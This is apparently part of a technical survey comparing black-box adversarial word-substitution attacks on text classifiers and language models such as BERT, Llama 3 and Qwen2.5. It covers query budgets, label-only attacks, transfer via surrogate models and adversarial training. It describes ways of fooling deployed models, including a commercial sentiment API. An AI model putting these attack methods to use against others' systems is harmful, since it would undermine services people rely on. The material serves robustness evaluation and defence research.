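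The extra classifier needs labelled training data for a similar task. To avoid using the victim model's own data, Maheshwary and colleagues trained it on Yelp reviews for attacks on IMDB and on IMDB reviews for attacks on Yelp. For MultiNLI, they used SNLI. An attacker can download such data for sentiment, but may find nothing comparable for a company's internal categories. Training on data that poorly matches the victim's task would probably weaken the ranking.

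The encoder also has to process every changed text in the ranking step, which means 760 texts for a 152-word review with 5 candidates per word. Maheshwary and colleagues report that their method used 75% fewer queries on average but was only 50% faster, so the work that doesn't count as queries offset part of the time saved by making fewer queries.

BBA needs no pretrained classifier. In direct comparisons on IMDB and Yelp across three search spaces, its success rate was 1.1 to 6.2 percentage points higher, and it used 27% to 46% fewer queries.

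### Finding influential words by splitting the text

Ranking the words in a 215-word IMDB review by deleting each in turn takes 215 queries. Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, reduce this by repeatedly halving the text and keeping the half whose removal hurts the prediction more. Each split takes two queries, so finding the first word to attack takes about 2 log₂(n) queries, or 16 for 215 words. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, this search took 17.2 queries on average.

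BinarySelect stores its query results in a tree and reuses them to find the next word. Finding ten words took 57 queries on IMDB. On the shorter AG's News texts it took 36, only slightly fewer than the 40 or so needed to delete each word in turn. In the worst case, when an attack needs every word, BinarySelect uses nearly twice as many queries as the text has words.

Splitting can also miss the most important word. If one half contains both "terrible" and "brilliant", removing that half may barely change the prediction, so the search moves to the other half. The word that deletion ranked first was missing from BinarySelect's top ten in 255 of 1,000 AG's News texts and 583 of 1,000 IMDB reviews. It was missing from ten randomly chosen words in 647 of the AG's News texts and 921 of the IMDB reviews.

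In full attacks on Yelp, BinarySelect used 32% fewer queries, but its success rate was 5 points lower. Belde and colleagues later found, with DistilBERT on IMDB, that whether it saves queries depends on how many words the attack may change. The table gives queries per successful attack, calculated from their average queries over all inputs.

| Most words changed | BinarySelect, success (%) | Deletion, success (%) | BinarySelect, cost per success | Deletion, cost per success |
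|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 18 | about 380 | about 1,290 |
| 5 | 17 | 27 | about 380 | about 930 |
| 15 | 37 | 56 | about 380 | about 500 |
| No limit | 98 | 99 | about 510 | about 440 |

BinarySelect uses far fewer queries when the attack may change only a few words, but it also succeeds less often. Without a limit on word changes, it no longer saves queries because it has to search too much of the text.

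Belde and colleagues' 2025 hybrid methods are meant to still use fewer queries early on, but without choosing worse words. Hybrid Select splits the text into N pieces and switches to deleting single words once a piece contains less than 10% of the text. With three pieces per split, a 215-word review needs three rounds of three queries to reach a piece of 8 words, then 8 more queries to test those words. The sentence-based method from the earlier comparison is a version of Hybrid Select. Dynamic Select instead sets N according to the text's length, using values that worked well on separate validation data.

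The table compares ordinary deletion with Hybrid Select using three pieces:

| Victim and data | Deletion | Hybrid Select |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 99 / 425 | 98 / 392 |
| GPT-2, IMDB | 90 / 593 | 98 / 475 |
| Llama 3, IMDB | 98 / 430 | 100 / 427 |
| Llama 3, AG's News | 67 / 155 | 66 / 152 |
| T5, Yelp | 74 / 525 | 69 / 543 |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 78 / 50 | 77 / 38 |

The query savings against Llama 3, the newest of the six victim models, were negligible. Combining Hybrid and Dynamic Select reduced the query count on IMDB to 415, about 3% below deletion. This combination is hard to recommend because it succeeded on only 69% of IMDB reviews against GPT-2 and 73% against GPT-Neo, while the other hybrids reached at least 97%.

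Even a perfect way of finding the words to change would still leave many queries. On IMDB, finding words by deletion takes roughly 215 of the 425 queries against DistilBERT, and trying synonyms takes most of the rest. The best sentence-level version used 362 queries but changed 9% of the words instead of 7%. If each changed word needs about 14 queries, as the deletion figures suggest, this version used only around 90 queries to find words but about 60 more than the deletion version did to replace them.

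### Higher success or lower cost

Whether these results contradict the 2020 benchmark depends on which older search each new method replaced. The first four rows below compare new methods with full greedy search or PSO, and the rest compare them with searches that replace words in a fixed order.

| New method and older search | Victim and data | Change in success (points) | Queries relative to older search |
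|---|---|---|---|
| Local search, PSO | BERT, SST-2 | +0.2 | 21% |
| BBA, PSO | BERT, MR | 0 | 6% |
| PARSE (width 8), greedy | TextCNN, Yelp | +0.4 | 32% |
| Attention and hashing, PSO | BERT, Yelp | −1.6 | 0.8% |
| Local search, TextFooler | BERT, MR | +14.4 | 480% |
| PARSE (width 8), WIR (UNK) | TextCNN, Yelp | +5.0 | 482% |
| BBA, PWWS | BERT, AG's News | +20.3 | 59% |
| Attention and hashing, PWWS | BERT, Yelp | −1.2 | 36% |

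The new methods mainly reduce the number of queries compared with greedy search and PSO. This supports the benchmark's finding that improving on an already thorough search adds little success. The larger gains over fixed-order searches also fit the benchmark, where WIR sometimes fell far behind full greedy search.

BBA's 20-point gain over PWWS is the strongest evidence against the idea that search matters little, because BBA also used fewer queries. An evaluator who relies on PWWS can greatly underestimate how vulnerable a model is, even with the search space held fixed. The gain doesn't show that BBA would beat full greedy search, which Lee and colleagues didn't run on AG's News.

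When queries are limited, a search method that needs fewer of them also succeeds more often. Maheshwary and colleagues compared several attacks using the same WordNet candidates and up to 1,000 queries per input. On 500 IMDB test reviews, their method found at least 200 more adversarial examples than the best older search. With no query limit, its success rate was slightly below PWWS's.

The published figures don't support a ranking of local search, PARSE and BBA, because results for even the same baseline vary too much between papers. For TextFooler against BERT on MR, Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 78.6% and Lee and colleagues report 89.2%. This 10.6-point difference is larger than most of the gains in the table. Different limits on text length and changed words may explain part of it.

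## Search and budgets when the model returns only a label

Every search compared so far uses the victim model's probabilities to decide what to try next. In the earlier example with replacements A, B and C, only the text with B and C scores above 0.5, so an attacker who saw only labels would get the original label for the other six combinations. Greedy search would have no basis for choosing among them. Word importance ranking has the same problem, because deleting each word of a 20-word review in turn usually gives the same label 20 times.

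An attacker can recover some of this information by averaging, for instance by keeping one word fixed, changing others at random and counting how often the label stays the same. But these estimates are noisy. If the label stays the same 85% of the time with one word kept and 75% with another, the attacker needs about 126 queries for each word to separate the two rates by two standard errors. Several of the comparisons below allow fewer queries than that for the whole text.

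### Starting from a text that already fools the model

Most label-only attacks avoid the problem by working backwards from a text that flips the label, however clumsy:

```
current = original text
for each word in a random order:
    replace it with a random candidate
    if current fools the model: stop
for each replaced word:
    restore the original word if current still fools the model
improve the replacements that remain
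```

The label-only attack by Maheshwary and colleagues first replaces up to 30% of the words. It then tests restoring each original word separately, and uses a sentence encoder to measure how similar each resulting text is to the original. It ranks the restorations that keep the text misclassified by this similarity and applies them in order until the original label returns. Finally, a genetic algorithm searches for better synonyms, using similarity to the original in place of the victim model's score.

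Restoring original words accounts for most of the reduction in the share of words changed. On Yelp reviews against BERT, the random start changed 24.3% of the words, restoration cut this to 9.7%, and the genetic algorithm then cut it to 6.7%. On IMDB, the figures were 20.1%, 6.0% and 3.1%.

The Yelp figures also allow a rough estimate of the number of queries needed. In a 152-word review, the random start replaces about 37 words and queries the model after each replacement. Testing the restorations takes another 37 queries, and restoring about 22 words takes roughly 23 more. These steps use about 97 queries of a 100-query budget before the genetic algorithm starts. Its first population can then need about 750 queries, because it may try 50 synonyms for each of the 15 remaining replacements.

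Later attacks mainly try to use fewer queries in this last step. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, 2024) uses a "transition" synonym for each changed word to avoid testing the whole list. *SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) samples five synonyms to find one that keeps the label flipped, called the anchor. It then tests only the synonyms close to the anchor, starting with the one most similar to the original word.

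Once the random start succeeds, the attacker has a text that fools the model and uses the remaining queries to make it more similar to the original. A larger budget therefore increases similarity more than the success rate, unless the evaluator limits how much the text may change. Under such a limit, a text that flips the label still counts as a failure until the search has restored enough of the original words.

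### The early results without a common budget

Maheshwary and colleagues tested their genetic attack on seven data sets and five types of victim model, but they set no query budget and reported no query counts. Against BERT on MR, the attack succeeded on about 91% of inputs and changed 10.7% of the words. TextFooler succeeded on about 87% and changed 16.7%, although it could use the model's probabilities.

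The attacks searched different spaces. TextFooler requires a minimum sentence similarity, while the label-only attack raises similarity but sets no minimum. The PSO results, 98.7% on IMDB and 78.9% on SNLI, match those that Zang and colleagues published for HowNet candidates, so they probably come from that paper. The genetic attack reached 94.8% on SNLI, 16 points above PSO, but it used embedding neighbours and changed 16.7% of the words, compared with 11.7% for PSO, so its lead is poor evidence of a better search.

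SSPAttack's comparison is better controlled for the label-only methods, because they all begin from the same random start and so have the same success rate. That rate was about 99% on MR and 95% on Yelp against BERT, calculated from the accuracies that Liu and colleagues report. SSPAttack changed 10.6% of the words on MR and 5.3% on Yelp. The genetic attack changed 13.3% and 7.0%, and TextHoaxer, which estimates a useful direction in the embedding space, changed 11.9% and 9.4%.

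These main results have no stated query budget. The same table lists the random start's success rate for TextFooler, which doesn't use a random start, and includes DeepWordBug, which changes characters instead of words. In separate tests on IMDB against an LSTM, with budgets from 100 to 1,000 queries, SSPAttack changed the fewest words at every budget. On 100 MR reviews submitted to Google Cloud's sentiment service, with 750 queries each, SSPAttack changed 7.7% of the words and TextHoaxer changed 8.1%.

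### One starting text and three budgets

The best-controlled evidence on budgets comes from *LBA*, which starts every label-only method with the same procedure and counts that procedure's queries towards the budget. LBA's own method changes the word at a random position, uses automatic quality measures to decide whether the new text is worth a query, and counts how often changes at each position have flipped the label. These counts gradually replace the missing word ranking.

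The table shows the percentage of words changed against BERT. The last two rows give success rates.

| Method | MR, 50 queries | MR, 100 | MR, 150 | Yelp, 200 | Yelp, 400 | Yelp, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 31.0 | 27.2 | 24.1 | 34.2 | 25.3 | 20.2 |
| TextHoaxer | 21.6 | 16.9 | 15.8 | 17.2 | 13.7 | 11.3 |
| LeapAttack | 23.6 | 17.0 | 14.7 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 12.6 |
| HQA-Attack | 25.2 | 16.2 | 14.4 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 12.9 |
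| LBA | 14.0 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| Success, all label-only methods | 90.7 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 97.1 | 99.4 | 99.6 |
| Success, TextFooler | 13.7 | 51.9 | 73.2 | 32.2 | 63.0 | 80.1 |

LBA leads at every budget, but the order of the older methods depends on the budget. On MR, TextHoaxer changes fewer words than HQA-Attack with 50 queries but more with 150. The same reversal occurs on AG's News between 100 and 300 queries. On Yelp and IMDB, TextHoaxer stays ahead of HQA-Attack at all three budgets, though its lead shrinks. Someone who tested only the largest MR budget would therefore choose HQA-Attack, which is the worse of the two at 50 queries.

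The genetic attack comes last everywhere in this comparison, but it beat TextHoaxer on Yelp in SSPAttack's main results. It probably had far more than 600 queries in that experiment, enough to run several generations.

TextFooler has low success rates despite its access to probabilities because it uses about 20 queries to rank the words of an MR review, and may then try dozens of candidates for the first word. The random start instead changes another word with every query. *TextHacker* (2022) reports a similar pattern on IMDB, where label-only attacks succeeded more often than the score-based genetic algorithm and PSO at budgets of up to 2,000 queries.

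However, many of these quick successes are not valid. Volunteers judged the sentiment of 50 MR texts that each label-only method had produced with 100 queries, and they chose the original sentiment for only 63% to 70% of them, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Success under a limit on changed words

LeapAttack's success rate varies widely between papers, probably mainly because they differ in how much of the text they let the attack change. With 100 queries per input against BERT on MR, the rate is 93.6% in *LBA*, 63.1% in *SEP-Attack* and 37.6% in *PivotAttack*, a paper from March 2026. LeapAttack changed 17.0% of the words in its successful texts in *LBA*, compared with 5.0% in *PivotAttack*. The BERT models also differ between the papers.

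*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text instead of a random one. It looks for a small set of "pivot" words that, when left unmasked, usually keep the label the same even if other words are masked at random. A bandit algorithm, which divides a limited number of trials among competing options, selects which words to test further. The attack then replaces the pivot words.

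They gave every attack 100 queries and tested eight victim models on five data sets, with 1,000 texts from each. These are their results against an LSTM, with the success rate followed by the percentage of words changed. The second and third rows are ablations of PivotAttack.

| Attack | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|
| PivotAttack | 16.8 / 1.4 | 50.6 / 5.1 |
| With a fixed 10% limit on changed words | 14.4 / 1.4 | 47.2 / 4.8 |
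| With random pivot words | 13.7 / 1.4 | 46.0 / 5.2 |
| LimeAttack | 11.9 / 2.5 | 48.3 / 5.0 |
| VIWHard | 13.3 / 1.5 | 47.3 / 5.2 |
| HyGloadAttack | 11.7 / 2.3 | 46.2 / 5.3 |
| LeapAttack | 10.9 / 2.6 | 45.2 / 4.9 |
| TextHacker | 14.5 / 5.9 | 44.9 / 5.9 |
| TextHoaxer | 9.5 / 2.3 | 42.8 / 4.8 |
| Genetic | 11.1 / 2.7 | 41.7 / 5.4 |

The version of PivotAttack with random pivot words is the closest any of these label-only comparisons comes to a random-order baseline. It beat six of the seven published attacks on Yelp and four of the seven on MR. Choosing the pivot words carefully added 3.1 points on Yelp and 4.6 on MR. Much of PivotAttack's advantage therefore comes from something other than how it chooses words, perhaps from starting at the original text, where it has no random changes to undo.

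The selection step can't be very precise with so few queries. PivotAttack allows it 80 of the 100, or about four per word in an average MR review. At the published settings, the bandit algorithm guarantees only that the chosen set's survival rate is within 0.9 of the best, with a probability of at least 15%. Since survival rates lie between 0 and 1, this guarantee is almost meaningless.

The attacks did not clearly share the same candidates or constraints. VIWHard takes its candidates from a language model, while PivotAttack uses embedding neighbours. PivotAttack also relaxes its limit on changed words when it has queries left, and the listed settings include no such rule for the other attacks. With the limit fixed at 10%, PivotAttack is slightly behind LimeAttack and VIWHard on MR and level with TextHacker on Yelp. Its lead over the best older attack may therefore come from a larger search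 space.

Against BERT, PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% of MR reviews and 9.7% of Yelp reviews. Its success rate was 93.5% on Yahoo questions against Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model that had not been trained for the task. But before the attack, that model sorted only 23.7% of the questions into the correct one of ten topics, so its correct answers were probably easy to change. After the model was trained for the task, its accuracy rose to 64.0% and PivotAttack's success rate fell to 46.2%.

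### Running several attacks in turn

In *OASIS*, published in August, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) run existing attacks in sequence. If the first attack fails, the next starts from the original text with whatever queries remain. They chose the order HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker using 100 MR reviews and BERT, and kept it for four other data sets and five other victim models.

The budget was 1,000 queries, with at most 10% of the words changed and a sentence similarity of at least 0.9. The other attacks evidently had similar limits, since none changed more than 7.6% of the words on average. The attacks still used different candidates, and a sequence that includes VIWHard can draw candidates from two sources.

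Against DistilBERT on Yelp, the sequence succeeded on 75.1% of inputs and changed 4.0% of the words, while HQA-Attack alone succeeded on 73.9% and changed 3.9%. Excluding the untrained Qwen2.5, the sequence's median gain over HQA-Attack alone was 3.75 points. On that model, HQA-Attack did badly and LimeAttack was the best single method, within 1 to 7 points of the sequence.

One control result is hard to explain. A sequence of the three strongest single attacks, starting with HQA-Attack, had a 49.5% success rate on Yahoo against the trained Qwen2.5, while HQA-Attack alone reached 55.8%. In the published procedure, the first attack gets the full budget and the others run only if it fails, so adding them can't reduce the success rate. The 7-point lead that Chen and colleagues report over this sequence is therefore doubtful.

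Five attacks appear both here and in the PivotAttack comparison, which shares two authors with this one. These are their success rates against DistilBERT:

| Attack | Yelp, 100 queries | Yelp, 1,000 | SST-2, 100 | SST-2, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextHoaxer | 7.0 | 63.8 | 20.0 | 36.6 |
| LeapAttack | 7.6 | 52.0 | 25.9 | 18.7 |
| LimeAttack | 8.0 | 19.0 | 27.8 | 31.6 |
| TextHacker | 8.0 | 19.0 | 27.1 | 15.1 |
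| VIWHard | 6.7 | 12.5 | 27.6 | 25.8 |

On Yelp, TextHoaxer goes from fourth to first as the budget grows, which makes sense for a method that starts with many changed words and needs queries to restore them. But the budget isn't the only difference. On SST-2, TextHacker's success rate fell from 27.1% to 15.1% with ten times as many queries, which more queries alone can't cause. The likely reasons are the tighter limits in *OASIS* and a different selection of sentences. *LBA*'s results are much better evidence that the ranking changes, because only the budget varies.

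### Ten queries and four other models

An attacker with similar models can do almost all of the search on them. *SEP-Attack*, published in April 2026, uses four surrogate models, which return probabilities and can be run without querying the victim. When the victim is BERT, the surrogates are ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a TextCNN.

The attack weights the surrogates in four different ways and runs ten rounds of search with each, producing up to 40 texts. In each round, it replaces important words until it passes its final limit on changes, then undoes the least useful ones. It submits only the ten texts most likely to transfer, so it needs at most 10 victim queries per input. The victim's label is enough to check whether a text has worked.

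These are the success rates against BERT:

| Data set | TextFooler, 100 queries | BBA, 100 | HQA-Attack, 100 | SEP-Attack, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 47.1 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 70.2 |
| AG's News | 18.8 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 58.8 |
| Yelp | 14.8 | 44.0 | 34.4 | 93.0 |
| IMDB | 7.1 | 45.4 | 27.8 | 99.1 |

The gaps on long texts partly reflect the choice of budget. TextFooler needs about 215 queries just to rank the words in an average IMDB review, so a budget of 100 usually runs out before its first replacement. SEP-Attack's limit of 0.15 presumably allows it to change about 32 words in the same review. The paper doesn't report how many words each attack changed or whether the other attacks had the same limit. The MR results are a fairer test because 100 queries are enough for a real search on those texts.

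With 10 queries per input, the attack also succeeded on 75.3% of 100 Yelp reviews against Google Cloud's service, compared with 37.1% for HQA-Attack with 100 queries. Against Llama 3 8B, it succeeded 65.0% of the time on Yelp and 38.7% on AG's News.

The method's low query count does not include the local computation, which took about 21 seconds on AG's News and 245 on Yelp, apparently per text. At that rate, 500 Yelp reviews would take about 34 hours. The attacker also needs surrogates that perform the same task.

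Here too, simpler versions of SEP-Attack did nearly as well as the full method. On AG's News, the full method succeeded on 58.8% of texts, compared with 57.3% when the surrogates had random weights and 58.4% without the step that picks the texts most likely to transfer. On Yelp, the ablation lists 99.1% for the full method, but the main results give 93.0%, and 99.1% is the figure for IMDB. If 93.0% is correct, the selection step added only 0.3 points on Yelp.

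## Effects of the search method on text quality, transfer and adversarial training

Two algorithms can flip the same prediction with different texts. In one example from Liu and colleagues, local search and PWWS used the same source of synonyms to change a film review's predicted label from negative to positive. Both replaced "poor" with "short", "bad" with "tough" and "pointless" with "superfluous". PWWS also changed "Mel" Gibson to "David" Gibson and "case" to "type". Local search flipped the label without those two changes, so they were probably unnecessary, but both texts count equally toward a success rate.

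### How much of the text each search changes

Yoo and colleagues compared the texts on inputs that every method attacked successfully. The table shows the averages for BERT on Yelp with GloVe candidates. Similarity is the angular similarity between sentence encodings. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts the words of a text, so a large increase suggests less natural writing.

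| Search | Words changed (%) | Similarity | Increase in perplexity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, width 8 | 3.2 | 0.950 | 20.1 |
| Greedy | 3.4 | 0.948 | 21.5 |
| WIR, PWWS | 4.4 | 0.942 | 27.3 |
| Genetic | 5.1 | 0.936 | 33.9 |
| WIR, gradient | 6.2 | 0.933 | 37.8 |
| WIR, UNK | 6.5 | 0.930 | 43.5 |
| PSO | 6.6 | 0.929 | 47.3 |
| WIR, random | 8.2 | 0.920 | 59.1 |

In a 152-word review, beam search changes about 5 words, while UNK and PSO change about 10. The methods rank in the same order on all three measures.

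Greedy and beam search can pick the strongest changes anywhere in the text, so they need only a few. WIR must replace the next word in its ranking, even if the best synonym hardly helps. Among the WIR orderings, PWWS comes closest to greedy search, probably because its ranking takes the synonyms into account. PSO makes some of its changes at random and stops at the first text that flips the label, without checking whether all the replacements are necessary.

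These differences appear even where success rates are equal. Against BERT on MR with GloVe candidates, beam search with width 8 changed 7.2% of the words, the genetic algorithm 8.2% and PSO 8.7%, although all three succeeded on 21.8% of inputs. With WordNet candidates, beam search and PSO had almost the same success rate, but beam search changed 10.1% of the words and PSO changed 16.1%. On SNLI with GloVe candidates, the two changed nearly the same share of words (5.6% and 5.8%), presumably because there were so few replacements to choose from.

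On Yelp, the shared inputs can include at most the 299 reviews that random order beat, so these averages describe the easier reviews.

Local search also compares changes across the whole text, and it usually changed fewer words than the searches it replaced. Against an LSTM on IMDB, it changed 5.0% of the words, while the genetic algorithm changed 8.0%. Its advantage over PSO was smaller, at 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points on IMDB and almost zero on SNLI.

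Changing fewer words didn't always lower perplexity. Against BERT on MR, local search changed 8.6% of the words and had an average perplexity of 533, while TextFooler's search changed 10.0% and had an average of 408. Local search succeeded on more reviews, so its average probably includes harder ones. A few very odd texts can also raise an average perplexity a lot.

An attacker can also remove unnecessary changes after the search. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), which trains detectors of machine-generated text, does this by restoring the original words one at a time and checking each time whether the text still fools the model. For a review with ten changed words, that takes about ten queries. On the Yelp reviews, beam search with width 8 used about 5,400 more queries per success than UNK. WIR followed by pruning might therefore achieve much of beam search's text quality with a small fraction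 of the queries, although it would not find the additional successes that beam search does.

### Where people and automatic measures disagree

Zhan and colleagues attacked an LSTM trained on MR, using candidates from HowNet. They applied automatic measures to 500 successful texts from each search. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk also rated the plausibility of 100 adversarial texts, apparently for each search, and of 100 unaltered reviews, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

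| Search | Added grammar errors | Similarity | Words changed (%) | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | – | – | – | 3.15 |
| Greedy | 0.064 | 0.905 | 8.8 | 3.35 |
| Beam, width 8 | 0.082 | 0.909 | 8.5 | 3.36 |
| PSO | 0.089 | 0.896 | 10.2 | 3.35 |
| Genetic | 0.074 | 0.880 | 11.2 | 3.37 |
| PARSE, width 8 | 0.077 | 0.895 | 9.8 | 3.39 |
| WIR, UNK | 0.097 | 0.897 | 10.0 | 3.45 |
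| Random | 0.094 | 0.881 | 11.7 | 3.68 |

The genetic algorithm changed about a third more words than beam search and had the lowest similarity, but people found its texts just as plausible as beam search's. Random search had almost the same similarity as the genetic algorithm but a much worse plausibility rating. In these comparisons, similarity alone was therefore a poor guide to how plausible people found the texts.

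The ratings are too imprecise to rank the better methods. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1, an average over 100 texts would have a standard error of 0.1, which is as large as the gap between greedy search and UNK. Even the unaltered reviews scored only 3.15. The grammar differences are also small. If the counts are averages per text, greedy search added about 32 errors across 500 texts and UNK about 48.

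Liu and colleagues asked three volunteer film fans to judge 100 texts from PSO and 100 from local search. Both sets came from attacks on BERT using SST-2 and HowNet candidates. The volunteers voted on each text's sentiment and rated it from 0 (machine-generated) to 4 (human-written).

| Text | Kept its original label (%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87 | 3.46 |
| PSO | 79 | 2.64 |
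| Local search | 78 | 2.69 |

Readers could easily tell that the altered texts were less natural, but saw hardly any difference between the texts produced by PSO and those produced by local search. This is a weak test of whether changing fewer words makes the text more natural, because the two searches changed similar shares of the words in this setting (8.1% for PSO and 7.9% for local search).

### Transfer to another model

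An adversarial text transfers if it also fools a model that the search never queried. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving BERT the texts that had fooled a BiLSTM, and vice versa. The table shows the percentage of texts that the second model misclassified.

| Data set | BiLSTM to BERT, PSO | BiLSTM to BERT, local search | BERT to BiLSTM, PSO | BERT to BiLSTM, local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
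| IMDB | 19.3 | 22.5 | 17.2 | 20.6 |
| SST-2 | 30.5 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| SNLI | 38.6 | 41.1 | 48.4 | 50.3 |

Local search did better in all six tests, by 1.9 to 5.2 percentage points. The absolute percentages exaggerate transfer because the second model also misclassifies some unaltered text. The BiLSTM, for example, misclassified about 16% of the original SST-2 reviews. The percentages also include any cases where a replacement changed the true sentiment and the second model correctly gave the new label.

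Zhan and colleagues tested transfer between an LSTM and a TextCNN, using 1,000 MR texts from each search. Texts from beam search transferred best, followed by those from PARSE with width 8, and widening PARSE's beam improved its transfer. The results in both papers favour searches that compare many strong replacements, but neither paper tests whether the advantage remains when the texts score equally high on the attacked model.

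That check would matter because most searches stop as soon as the label flips, which may leave the text just past the first model's decision boundary. A second model with a slightly different boundary could still classify it correctly. *SEP-Attack* keeps replacing words even after its surrogates' predictions have flipped. It also favors texts whose close variants fool the surrogates too, on the theory that an isolated success is probably a quirk of those models. An attacker who wants transfer may therefore accept more changed words than one who wants the least noticeable text.

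### A cheaper search for adversarial training

Adversarial training repeats the attack thousands of times. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduces A2T, a method designed to make this practical. The model first trains for one pass on the original data. Before each of three further passes, A2T attacks the current model until the number of successful altered texts reaches 20% of the training set size or it runs out of inputs. The model then trains on the original and altered texts together, using the original labels.

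Three passes over a Yelp training set of 30,000 reviews require 18,000 adversarial texts. If query counts match the 2020 benchmark's averages for BERT with GloVe candidates, beam search with width 8 would need about 100 million queries for the successful attacks alone, which would take 11.6 days at 10 milliseconds per query. WIR with the gradient ordering would need about 1 million queries, which would take under 3 hours.

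A2T uses the gradient ordering instead of TextFooler's deletion ordering. In the benchmark, the two orderings had nearly equal success on these reviews with embedding neighbours, so A2T loses little success by using the gradient ordering, which takes less computation. The gradient ordering would be riskier with HowNet candidates, where its success rate was 14 points lower.

A2T also replaces TextFooler's sentence encoder, which can take up 9 GB of GPU memory, with a DistilBERT model that needs about a tenth as much. Yoo and Qi timed attacks on 1,000 IMDB reviews:

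| Attack | Seconds |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17,268 |
| TextFooler with gradient ordering | 8,760 |
| A2T | 5,988 |

Changing only how the attack orders words for replacement halved the running time. A2T's full saving over TextFooler is smaller per adversarial text, because its stricter constraints let fewer attacks succeed. Against the same kind of BERT model on IMDB, A2T succeeded on 42.9% of inputs and TextFooler on 85.0%. If those rates held in the timing test, each successful text took about 14 seconds with A2T and 20 seconds with TextFooler. Many of TextFooler's additional successes probably changed the text's meaning, though, so training on them would teach the model wrong labels.

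Successful attacks also become rarer as training makes the model more robust. A2T's success rate on IMDB fell to 12.7% after training. At that rate, 4,000 successes would take about 31,500 attacks, but the training set has only 20,000 reviews. *Iron Sharpens Iron* avoids this shortage by also training on failed attacks, using the most heavily changed text from each.

The table shows attack success rates (%) against BERT before and after A2T training. The training did not use the last three attacks.

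| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| PSO | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

On IMDB, adversarial training clearly protected against other attacks, but on MR and SNLI the protection was usually slight. BERT's accuracy on unaltered text barely changed, rising by 0.2 to 0.5 points on three data sets and falling by 0.1 on SNLI. When Yoo and Qi varied the share of IMDB reviews to attack, 20% produced the most robust model, so attacking every training text would have used more computation without improving robustness.

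The choice of candidates affected the results here too. When the same search used replacements from a masked language model, accuracy on unaltered text fell on all four data sets. Yoo and Qi did not train with a slower search in A2T's own search space, so their results don't show how much robustness is lost by using the faster one.

### Whether a stronger search trains a stronger model

Liu and colleagues retrained a model on adversarial IMDB reviews from either PWWS or local search, with the same WordNet candidates. (Their table names BERT as the victim, but its starting success rates match those of a convolutional network elsewhere in the paper.)

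| Attack after retraining | Success before | Drop after training on PWWS texts (points) | Drop after training on local search texts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 82.8 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Local search | 85.6 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Texts from local search gave 1.3 to 2 points more protection, but local search used about four times as many queries per attack on the convolutional network. A developer with a fixed query budget could have made several times as many texts with PWWS, and the experiment doesn't test whether that would have worked better.

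Zhan and colleagues retrained an LSTM on 1,000 MR texts from each of several searches. Training on texts from PARSE with width 8 gave the highest average accuracy under attack, even though beam search was the more successful attack. The comparison again used equal numbers of texts and did not account for the queries needed to produce each one.

*Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) included a baseline that added four or eight random synonym variants of each training text, using no search and no queries. On two sentiment tasks and a question-answering task, this baseline matched or beat the usual approach of attacking a trained model once and retraining on the results, and it was about ten times faster.

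Search did substantially improve robustness on all three tasks when the attack ran at every training step against the current model, but this took much more computation. The difference is probably because texts made in advance target weaknesses of the old model, which the retrained model may not share. A2T falls between the two approaches because it makes new texts before each pass through the training data.

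Ivgi and Berant also reduced the number of queries in each search step. Their attack, BFF, masks each word in turn to choose which one to replace, then tries candidates only at that position. With 10 words and 5 candidates each, this takes 15 queries, compared with 50 for greedy search. BFF also keeps the texts it passed over, so it can return to one if further changes to the current text stop helping.

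### Testing with a stronger search than the one used in training

A robustness test needs the strongest search the budget allows, because a missed attack makes a model look safer than it is. Speed matters more in adversarial training, where a missed attack usually means only that the developer has to attack another input.

Ivgi and Berant followed this split. They allowed 1,000 queries per attack in training, then tested each input with both BFF and TextFooler at 2,000 queries each. They counted an input as robust only if both attacks failed. Earlier work on HotFlip, an attack that mainly changes characters, used a weaker attack in training than in testing. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) reports that the model was trained without beam search but tested with it. The model gained some robustness, but its accuracy under attack stayed below its original accuracy.

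Testing only with the attack used in training would have missed that weakness. A developer who trains with gradient-ordered WIR can test the model with both WIR and beam search in the same search space. If training sharply lowers WIR's success rate but barely changes beam search's, it has mostly stopped WIR from finding the adversarial examples without removing them.
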